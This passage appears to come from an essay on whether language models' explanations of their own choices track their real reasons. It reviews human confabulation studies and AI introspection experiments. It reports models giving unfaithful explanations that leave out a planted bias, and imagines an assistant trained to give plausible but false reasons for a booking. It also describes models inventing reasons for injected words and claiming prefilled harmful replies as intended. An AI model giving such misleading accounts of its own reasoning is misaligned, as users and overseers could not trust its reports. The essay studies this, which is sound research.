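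They also consider a more charitable reading. "I chose a simple AABB rhyme scheme" might correspond to something real, because each rhyming couplet the model had written helped to produce the next. Imitation can therefore produce a true sentence, but it produces false ones by the same method and in the same confident tone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that models learn from data that include demonstrations of introspection, so they may make up claims about their own states without any internal examination.

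The second source is training on how to speak about oneself. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually answered, falsely, that as a large language model it had no such setting. That answer is unlikely to come from diaries and novels, because human authors don't describe themselves as large language models. It may come from training examples in which developers showed the model how to describe itself, or from text written by other chatbots, but the experiment did not trace its origin.

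Suppose a developer rewards a booking assistant for explanations that users find clear and relevant. A rater sees the request, the booking and the explanation, but not the model's activations. "Because of your meeting" gets a high score whenever the flight lands before noon, including when the model took the first flight on the list. The assistant therefore learns to give explanations that suit the booking, even if they are incorrect. A developer could also reward the sentence "I'm only a program, so I don't have reasons". The model would then write this whether or not it had reasons, so its denial would be no better evidence than the original claim.

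Training need not have this effect. Developers could reward a report only when it matches an internal state they have measured or changed. Even so, the model might learn to infer the right answer from some other clue. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this problem with a task in which models report simple internal signals, chosen so that researchers can check the causal structure of the mechanism behind the reports.

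### Stockings and faces

People also learn from others how to explain what they do, so we can test the argument on them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost all of them denied it. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

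Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the shoppers asked themselves, in effect, what makes a person prefer one pair of stockings, and gave a plausible answer, such as the knit or the weave, without looking back at how they had reached their judgement. In a later experiment that tested this idea, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgement.

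For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' reports correlated at −0.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders were about as inaccurate. The reports about intelligence were accurate, apparently because the readers shared a correct theory of what makes someone seem intelligent. They would probably have said much the same if the details had influenced them differently.

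The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection. One way to develop this objection is to suppose that the last pair's position made its weave look finer, and that a shopper chose it because it looked finer. Her reason rested on a mistake, as did the reason of Davidson's passenger, who boarded the plane for London, Ontario. "Because of the weave" would then correctly state her operative reason, though it would leave out what gave her that reason.

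It is harder to defend some of the explanations that Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) collected in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Counting every later sign of suspicion, they detected at most 26% of the switches.

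Most of them explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, so it couldn't have been the reason for their original choice. Others cited a feature of the face they had picked, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so some trace of the original reason had evidently survived.

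Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up explanations of their real choices too, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A person who believes she was handed the card she chose may misremember her choice and then look for reasons to fit it, but she might have reported her reasons correctly if nobody had deceived her. Deceiving a language model in this way requires no sleight of hand. Comșa and Shanahan point out that anyone can give a model the record of another model's conversation, and it will continue as if it had taken part. An investigator could therefore ask it to explain a booking it never made.

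*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people sometimes know their reasons. In the main studies, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or traffic noise for a home. The participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accurate judgements about them, but were less accurate than the participant. The participants therefore seem to have known something that they hadn't worked out from their own behaviour.

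This result concerns general weights over many choices, and a person could know those without knowing why she chose one particular home. But together the studies show a serious weakness in the debunking argument. Nerve cells presumably produced all of these reports, and a full account of the nerve cells need not contain the word "reason". Yet some reports were accurate because people shared a sensible theory, some were wrong, and some apparently drew on knowledge that only the speaker had. If having a mechanical explanation made a report worthless, the reports would not differ in these ways.

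### Reports as commitments

So far, "I chose it because of your meeting" has counted as testimony about a past cause, but people often use such sentences differently. A woman who says "I'm taking the early flight because I have a meeting at noon" knows this without having watched herself pack and formed a hypothesis. Philosophers call this practical knowledge, which Anscombe described as knowledge without observation. If the woman then walks to the wrong gate, she goes to the right one instead of revising her statement.

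Her statement can also express a commitment. If the meeting moves to the evening, a friend may ask why she is still leaving at dawn, and she should either change her plans or give another reason. Explaining what caused her statement doesn't cancel the commitment, just as a promise still binds someone after a psychologist explains why he made it.

This account works well for many sentences about what someone is doing or about to do. It works less well for "I chose it", because a commitment made today can't change what caused yesterday's choice. The poisoner may sincerely stand by pity as his reason and let it guide everything he does from now on, and still have poisoned Charles to get him out of the way.

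For a model, it therefore matters whether the reason comes before or after the booking. Suppose the model first writes "The meeting is at noon, so she needs the flight that lands at 10:40", and this text leads it to make the booking. Writing the reason down then helps to make it true, somewhat as a person's intention does. An explanation the model writes after the booking can't do this, but it can affect what the model does next. If the user says her meeting has moved to six, the model may use its earlier explanation, which is still in the conversation, and offer her the cheaper flight. It could do this even if it had originally just taken the first flight listed, so acting consistently with a stated reason doesn't prove that it was the original reason.

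Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that models make commitments. He accepts that a system may represent its own workings and report them reliably. But in his view, undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge what you say, impose sanctions and hold you to the consequences. He calls this a criterion of position, not behaviour, so no test of a model's behaviour could show that the model meets it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a place.

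If Fenoglio is right, someone other than the assistant must answer for the booking, perhaps the company that sells it. That matters a great deal when the user wants her money back, but it doesn't settle whether the meeting was the model's reason. A report that tracked the reason would be useful to her even if it committed nobody to anything, just as a fuel gauge is useful even though it has no place in the practice of giving reasons.

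### Two definitions of introspection

A report that tracks its author's reason may seem to require introspection, which researchers define in different ways. Comșa and Shanahan call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They leave consciousness out of the definition.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote a plain fact about the size of elephants and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote something wild about stampeding hordes and answered "high". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from the style to the right answer. They count this as a minimal case of introspection.

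Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example about a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes up. If he concludes that he has a fever, a causal process links his bodily state to his accurate report, but he hasn't introspected. Anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access:

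*A system introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any method open to an outsider who has no inside knowledge of the case and spends no more computation.*

Gemini's judgement fails this test if another model could guess the temperature equally well from the same sentence about elephants. Song and colleagues tried this with four newer models and found no advantage for self-reports.

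The two definitions give different results when a model works out its reason from public evidence. Suppose a model books the 10:40 flight because of the meeting, then rereads the conversation, sees that it chose the only flight that lands before noon, and infers that the meeting must have been why. The case seems to fit the first definition, because the reason caused the booking, which in turn led to an accurate report. It doesn't fit the second, because the user could have made the same inference. The human studies also differ on whether people do better than outsiders. The people choosing homes did, but the women who rated the job applicant did not.

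For someone deciding whether to rely on a model's explanations, the second definition is usually more relevant, since an explanation she could have guessed tells her nothing new. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) says that privileged access determines whether a report depends on internal states that outsiders can't reach or on inference from public evidence. But if introspection requires an advantage over outsiders, a model would cease to introspect once engineers invented an easy and reliable way to read its activations, even though nothing in the model had changed and its reports were as accurate as before.

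The first definition has a different weakness, similar to the problem of deviant causal chains. Suppose comparing the times leads a model to book the early flight, making any booking triggers an explanation, and the explanation always mentions a meeting if there is one. The reason helped cause an accurate report, but the model would have given the same report if it had acted on a different reason. Comșa and Shanahan ask for a "relevant" causal connection and could use that word to exclude this case, but they would probably need the idea of tracking to say what makes the connection relevant.

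### Two models and a missing meeting

Suppose an investigator gives the flight request to two models, A and B, 100 times each. She then deletes the meeting from the request and repeats each run with the same random numbers, so that each original run is paired with a new one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Books the early flight when the request mentions the meeting | 90 | 90 |
| Cites the meeting as its reason in those runs | 80 | 80 |
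| Books the early flight when the meeting is missing | 86 | 25 |
| Early bookings that depended on the mention of the meeting | 4 to 14 | 65 to 75 |

The last row follows from the others. Model A booked the early flight 90 times with the meeting and 86 times without it, so at least four of the 90 bookings must have changed. Without the meeting, it failed to book the early flight in only 14 runs, so at most 14 can have changed. The same reasoning gives 65 to 75 changed bookings for Model B. With so few runs, chance could easily explain A's drop from 90 to 86, but not B's drop from 90 to 25.

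So the two models give the same explanation equally often but differ greatly in how often the booking depends on the meeting. In at least 66 of the 80 runs in which A cited the meeting, it would have booked the same flight without it. That is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that A usually acts on something else, such as a general preference for early flights. In some of those runs, the meeting may have produced the booking, with the general preference only as a backup, as self-interest may have been for the poisoner. B would have booked a different flight without the meeting in at least 55 of the 80 runs in which it cited the meeting. Even so, B may follow the crude rule that anyone with a meeting needs an early flight. The investigator would have to move the meeting to the evening, instead of deleting it, to exclude that.

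If she rules out the crude rule, most of B's explanations are probably true, but they may still not track B's reasons. Suppose the meeting made the difference in 70 of B's 90 early bookings but not in the other 20. If B's explanations tracked its reasons fairly well, it might cite the meeting in 68 of the 70 and 12 of the 20. If B had merely learned to mention meetings, it might cite the meeting in 62 of the 70 and 18 of the 20, or about nine times in ten whether or not the meeting mattered. Both patterns produce 80 explanations that cite the meeting, and the table can't distinguish them because it doesn't show which runs those explanations came from.

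Looking at what B writes when the meeting is missing would not help either. B will presumably stop citing the meeting, but it would do that even if it were only repeating the user's words. Deleting the meeting removes both a possible reason and a topic of conversation.

A better test would change the reason while keeping the request and the booking the same. Suppose the 10:40 flight is now also the cheapest, so that B would book it either for the meeting or for the price. In half of the runs, the investigator blocks the meeting time from influencing the choice of flight. She must leave the rest of the computation alone, because if she erased the meeting, B might fail to mention it only because it lacked the information. Every run ends with the same booking. If B cites the price more often and the meeting less often in the blocked runs, its explanations track its reasons at least to some extent.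 An observer who saw only the request and the booking could not tell which runs were blocked.

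## Experiments on models' reports about their own choices

Blocking the meeting time while keeping the request and the booking the same would be difficult, and most published experiments do only part of this. Researchers change something in a model or its input and check whether the model's report about itself also changes, as it should if the report tracks what it describes. When the report is correct, they also have to address the possibility that the model may have inferred the answer from the visible text or general knowledge, as an outsider could.

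### Explanations that leave out a cause

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in questions they gave to language models, and the models did not mention it when they explained their answers. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, cite this work as a warning that a chain of thought often misrepresents the computation behind an answer. A booking assistant would fail in the same way if it chose a flight because it was first on the list but gave the user's meeting as the reason.

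If a planted bias changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has omitted a cause. The reason it gives may still be true, since the bias may have made that reason look stronger, as the stockings' position may have made their weave look better. To rule this out, an experimenter would also have to change the cited consideration and see whether the answer stayed the same.

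In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the circuits that a Claude model used to add two numbers. When they asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the method taught in schools (add the ones, carry if necessary, add the tens), but its circuits had used a different method. Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, mentions this kind of failure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a set of experiments he published in October 2025.

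The error is understandable, because the text the model learned from included countless descriptions of carrying the one but presumably none of the model's own circuits. Its answer is also a good way to show that the sum is right, just as a person who remembers that twelve twelves are 144 might justify the answer by working it out on paper. The justification becomes misleading when someone takes it as an account of how the model got the answer. Similarly, "Because of your meeting" can be an excellent justification for the 10:40 flight without describing how the flight was chosen.

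### Predicting oneself

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that another model couldn't learn from its behaviour. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's responses. The first model's predictions were more accurate. General knowledge doesn't easily explain the difference, because the second model had been trained on the first one's behaviour.

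However, the two models also differed from each other. In a separate paper, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald argue that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most closely. They found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would explain. Similarly, an identical twin might predict your choices better than a well-informed stranger could, without any access to your mind. Lindsey thinks that a model does benefit from having its own learned concepts to work with, but that this doesn't show it examining its own processing.

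Predicting an act also differs from knowing the reason for it. A man may know he will order the fish without knowing why he always does. Rudolf Laine and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing reasons. They gave models a scenario in which either of two decision rules could apply, and asked which rule the model would use. All the models did only marginally better than chance, although some, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, had been fairly good at predicting their own outputs. Developers have replaced these models several times since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between the two tasks suggests that a model can be fairly good at predicting its outputs without being able to report the rule behind them.

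A model can be right about itself without checking the state it reports on. In one model that Anthropic's researchers studied, the mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar appears to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about the person. The model could therefore correctly say that it doesn't know someone without having searched for any facts about them.

### Reporting weights that training has set

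Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) studied reports that come closer to giving reasons. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights on the attributes of the options. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

Because the weights were random, a model that simply described what people usually care about would get them wrong. It also couldn't work out the weights from its choices, because it couldn't see those choices when it answered. The reports therefore depended on something that training had changed inside the model.

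A model's reports may match its choices without being based on what drives them. Training might have separately taught the model to choose in a certain way and to describe itself in a certain way. Its reports and choices would then share a cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do.

Another experiment from 2025 makes this somewhat less likely. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that models trained to take risks in their decisions describe themselves as risk-seeking. Atticus Wang and colleagues then produced the risky behaviour by adding only a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's activations in one direction. The models still reported the tendency, so the same shift affected both their choices and their descriptions of themselves. But if the vector simply represents risk, it may push everything the model writes towards risk, including its answers about itself.

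As with the people who chose between homes, accurate weights also leave individual choices unexplained.

### Inserting a concept

Lindsey wanted evidence that could separate a model's recognition of a state from its merely expressing that state. He sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness:

1. The model's description of its internal state is accurate.
2. The description tracks the state, because the state helps to cause it.
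3. The influence runs through the model's internal processing, and not through text that it has already written.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just put the state into words.

The third condition resembles the demand of Song, Lederman and colleagues for privileged access, since a model has no privileged access to its own writing, which anyone can read. The fourth excludes the unexciting explanation of the risk experiment. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as it would for almost any answer, and finish with "love" because of the stimulation. The report is accurate and depends on the state, but the model hasn't recognized anything. Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence that models meet the fourth condition.

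To change a model's internal state directly, he used a vector for each of 50 words. For "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. He then added the result to the model's activations while it was processing an unrelated prompt:

*h′ = h + αv*

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer, *v* is the vector for bread, and *α* sets the strength of the insertion.

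In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model first said that it had noticed something, without yet mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the layer and injection strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, no publicly released Claude model he tested claimed to detect a thought.

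The model couldn't have inferred the insertion from its own words, because it hadn't yet mentioned the concept. To test whether an insertion might have made it more inclined to say yes to anything, Lindsey used the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strength he had used for detection, the model didn't say yes any more often. He also suspected it might claim to have detected a thought just to get a chance to talk about bread. When he invited it to name any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, it still detected the insertion in 18% of 50 trials.

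Most trials nevertheless failed. In one, the inserted concept was the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but remarked that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the proportion of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. He warns that even in successful trials, the model may have invented its descriptions of how the thought felt.

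### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was none, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen detected 53.9% of injected thoughts at the best layer and Llama detected 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

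When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the models had partial access to the concept the researchers inserted, at least some of their wrong guesses should have been close in meaning, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relationship between the wrong guesses and the inserted concepts. The models' guesses leaned towards common, concrete and pleasant things.

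Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the insertion before the model began its reply. Qwen detected the insertions about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the insertion was in the middle or later layers. Its correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than its wrong ones. So the models seem to detect that something is unusual, and the correct word often appears only because the continuing insertion makes the model produce it. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may know something has affected them and invent an account of what it was.

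Their most useful controls were questions closer in form to the original one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injected thought as to report that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it clearly reported injections into itself more often than into another model, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and 16.3% of its coherent replies said that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so some real detection remains. But ordinary factual questions had revealed little bias towards yes, which suggests that Lindsey's questions about things like breathing underwater could miss this kind of bias.

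Wording also mattered a great deal in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), which reproduced the 20% success rate in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B but found that performance collapsed when the question became multiple-choice or the yes-or-no question was reworded. The same model could classify insertions as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with 70% accuracy, against 25% by chance. This fits the idea that a model may detect the size of a disturbance more easily than its meaning.

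A model may also deny being in a state that is detectable in its activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model almost always denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last few layers. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been inserted. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an insertion can make a concept more likely to appear in an answer without the model recognizing it.

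Training after the first stage seems important for detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports no false alarms across varied prompts, and the strongest detection when the model was playing the assistant it had been trained to be. In Lindsey's experiments, models with only the first stage of training had a detection rate no higher than their false alarm rate.

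Others are unconvinced. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication in open models and concludes that they don't meet Lindsey's third or fourth condition. It compares them to someone who learns that he is angry only by seeing his face in a mirror. Another post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failure with the same model in which Lederman and Mahowald found detection. The two results are hard to reconcile, though the choice of layer, strength and wording could explain much of the difference. Results in open models don't settle what happens in Claude, which outsiders can't modify in this way.

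### A word the model didn't choose

In the injection experiments, the model reports a disturbance. Lindsey's test of reported intention has more to do with agency, because the model has to say whether it meant to do something. It goes as follows:

1. The experimenter shows the model a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and asks for the first word it thinks of.
2. Instead of letting the model answer, the experimenter writes a random word, such as "bread", as though the model had said it. Engineers call this a prefill.
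3. The experimenter asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

Models usually answer, correctly, that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but inserted the vector for bread into the model's activations while it was reading the sentence about the clock, before the word "bread" appeared. The model then often said that it had meant to say the word.

He ran this experiment with 50 sentence-word pairs and used another Claude model to judge whether each reply disowned the word. Inserting the matching concept within a certain range of layers made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often. Opus 4 showed a similarly large effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

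The visible text was the same with and without the insertion, so a model reading only that text would have had no grounds for changing its answer. General knowledge about which words go with clocks was the same too. Three further checks exclude some other explanations:

- *A different concept.* Lindsey inserted the vector for some other random word, and this didn't have the same effect. The insertion had to match the word that the model was supposed to have said, so a mere disturbance wasn't enough.
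- *A later insertion.* He inserted the matching concept while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word. This didn't make it more willing to claim the word, so having bread represented at the time of answering was not enough either.
- *Copying the sentence.* He asked the model to repeat the sentence about the clock during the insertion, to make sure that the vector hadn't simply overwritten what it read.

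These are good controls. The second also distinguishes this test from the imagined stimulation that makes a model say "love". If the vector had only made the model more likely to talk about bread, it should have had the same effect when applied during the question. The model's answer evidently depended on what its activations had represented *before* the word appeared, which is what an answer about intention should depend on.

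Unlike in Lederman and Mahowald's findings, the content of the insertion mattered here. A model may be poor at naming an unfamiliar state and still be able to check whether a given word agrees with an earlier one, just as people often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled. Insertion also worked best at a different layer from the one that was best for detecting injected thoughts, so Lindsey suspected that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

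### Having an intention and acting on it

Without the insertion, the model correctly called "bread" an accident, but with it, the model wrongly said that it had meant to say the word. The experimenter had written "bread" in both versions of the conversation.

The model may have had something like an intention to say "bread" after the insertion, and perhaps would have said it if allowed to answer, but that intention didn't produce the word. Similarly, a man might be about to push open a door when a hidden motor opens it. If he then says that he opened the door, his report matches what he intended, but he is wrong that his intention caused the door to open.

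Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it also applies to intentions. Lindsey's test shows that a model's report can track whether a matching state came before the word, but not that it tracks whether that state *caused* the word. In this experiment, the report was wrong precisely when a matching state came before the word without causing it. That rarely happens in ordinary conversations, because nobody inserts words into the model's output. Checking for a match is then a fairly reliable way to tell whether an output was intended, though a model can be fooled, as people were when Johansson and colleagues handed them the wrong photograph.

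The same could happen with the flight. Suppose a fault in the booking software buys the 10:40 ticket while the model is still comparing prices. If the model's activations already represent the noon meeting and the flight that suits it, the model might say that it meant to book that flight. It would be reporting a real plan but taking credit for a purchase it didn't make.

It is also unclear what the inserted state represents. Lindsey calls it an intention because he obtained the vector from moments when the model was about to talk about the word. But he acknowledges a range of possibilities, from the model retrieving what it had been going to say to the model ignoring that and working out anew from the sentence what it would have said. An insertion on the words of the sentence might alter the second process too, by making a sentence about a clock seem related to bread. The model would then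 accept the word because it seemed to fit.

Copying the sentence doesn't exclude this, since a person can repeat a sentence word for word and still misread it. A better control would use Lederman and Mahowald's idea of asking about somebody else. After the insertion, the experimenter could ask whether "bread" would be a natural word for another reader to think of. If the model became just as likely to say yes to that, its answer about itself would probably be a judgement about the sentence. If only its answer about itself changed, the case for a remembered intention would be much stronger.

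When the model accepted the word as its own, it also explained why bread had come to mind, although bread was in its activations only because Lindsey had put it there. In one of his two examples, the model gave a plausible story and stood by it. In the other, it began to explain but then retreated, seemingly because the story was too strange. So whether the model claimed the word depended on an internal state, but it made up its reason for the word. A model that says "I chose it because of your meeting" is claiming both that it made the choice and why, and the user is mostly interested in why.

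### Text that the model wrote itself

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of the same distinction without inserting anything. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token by its entropy:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading those of any other model. If the difference had arisen only because one model wrote more predictable prose, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. A version of Llama that had been through only the first stage of training did not have lower entropy on its further-trained counterpart's text than on the other models'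 text.

Trained models also seem to have largely settled on a topic before the first token of their reply to an open-ended prompt. When the researchers forced the reply to begin with a different topic, the entropy went up. This resembles the planning of rhymes, except that the plan is for the topic of the whole reply.

None of this requires a model to have any idea of itself, because it can respond differently to its own words without recognizing them as its own. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. A model's own words are less surprising to it, and the signal affects how confident its next predictions are.

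When asked, models could also report whether someone had prefilled their reply. G. and Lindsey tested whether this ability uses the same signal and found that it relies on a different mechanism, which operates only just before the model makes its judgement. A statement such as "I meant to say that" therefore probably results from a check that the question prompts, rather than from a sense of authorship that the model had all along.

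The check can also rely on the wrong evidence. Nguyen and colleagues asked ten open models Lindsey's question after prefilling the start of harmful replies that the models would normally have refused to write. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of these replies. When they denied intending a reply, they mostly cited their safety rules. A model can give that answer by judging what it *should* have said, without recalling what it had intended to say. Lindsey's insertion rules out this sort of inference from visible text.

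The wording of the question again made a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had *tampered* with the reply, the larger Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not someone had. Training models to answer the intention question more accurately didn't improve their answers about tampering. It should have improved both if the models had learned to consult a general record of where their words came from. This case is also less clear-cut than "bread", because the model writes most of the reply itself once the opening is in place, and it isn't obviously wrong to say that it meant the part it wrote.

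### States that a model can put into words

A model might report some of its reasons accurately and be unable to report others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) offers an explanation. It introduces a method for finding the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, and calls the set of these the J-space. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that only a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech, deliberate thought and planning.

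Anthropic reports that different processes in Claude can draw on the same representation in its J-space. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic also found that the contents of the J-space help cause the model's answers on some tasks. But most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers stopped Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

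If this is right, it could explain why reports about some processes fail. Perhaps the circuits for adding two numbers work mostly outside the J-space, so the model can't access their steps and describes the schoolbook method instead. Researchers could test this guess by looking for the steps of the addition in the J-space. Similarly, a model that uses its J-space to compare flight arrival times with the time of a noon meeting would be well placed to report the comparison, but a preference for the first flight on the list might influence the booking without becoming reportable.

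A model may be able to report a representation without knowing what effect it had. It could have the noon meeting in its J-space, truthfully mention having it in mind, and still be wrong to cite it as the reason for its choice.

### The results side by side

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed. Several that seem to succeed show only that a report depends on *something* inside the model.

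| Experiment | What the researchers manipulated | Whether the report followed | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bias (Turpin and colleagues) | A bias in the question | No, explanations left the bias out | Whether the reasons the models gave also played a part |
| Addition in a Claude model | Nothing; they compared its account with its circuits | No, it described the schoolbook method | Whether the steps were available for it to report |
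| Self-prediction (Binder and colleagues) | Which model made the prediction | Yes, a model predicted itself better than a second model did | Whether similarity alone gives the advantage |
| Attribute weights (Plunkett and colleagues) | The weights, through training | Yes | Whether the state behind the choices also produced the report, and what settled any one choice |
| Injected thoughts (Lindsey) | A concept in the activations | In about 20% of trials with Claude Opus 4.1 | Why most trials fail, and how detection works |
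| Injected thoughts in open models (Lederman and Mahowald) | The same, with 821 concepts | Often for detection, seldom for the right concept | How much comes from a bias towards yes with questions of this kind |
| Reported intention (Lindsey) | A matching concept before a prefilled word | Yes, models disowned the word less often | Whether they recall an intention or reread the sentence, and whether they can tell that a matching state had no effect |
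| Prefilled harmful replies (Nguyen and colleagues) | The opening of the reply | Partly, since models still claimed 25.3% as intended | How far they recall an intention at all, given their appeals to safety |
| A model's own text (G. and Lindsey) | Who had written the text | Yes, in the model's confidence, and also in words when asked about prefills | Why the spoken judgement uses a separate mechanism |
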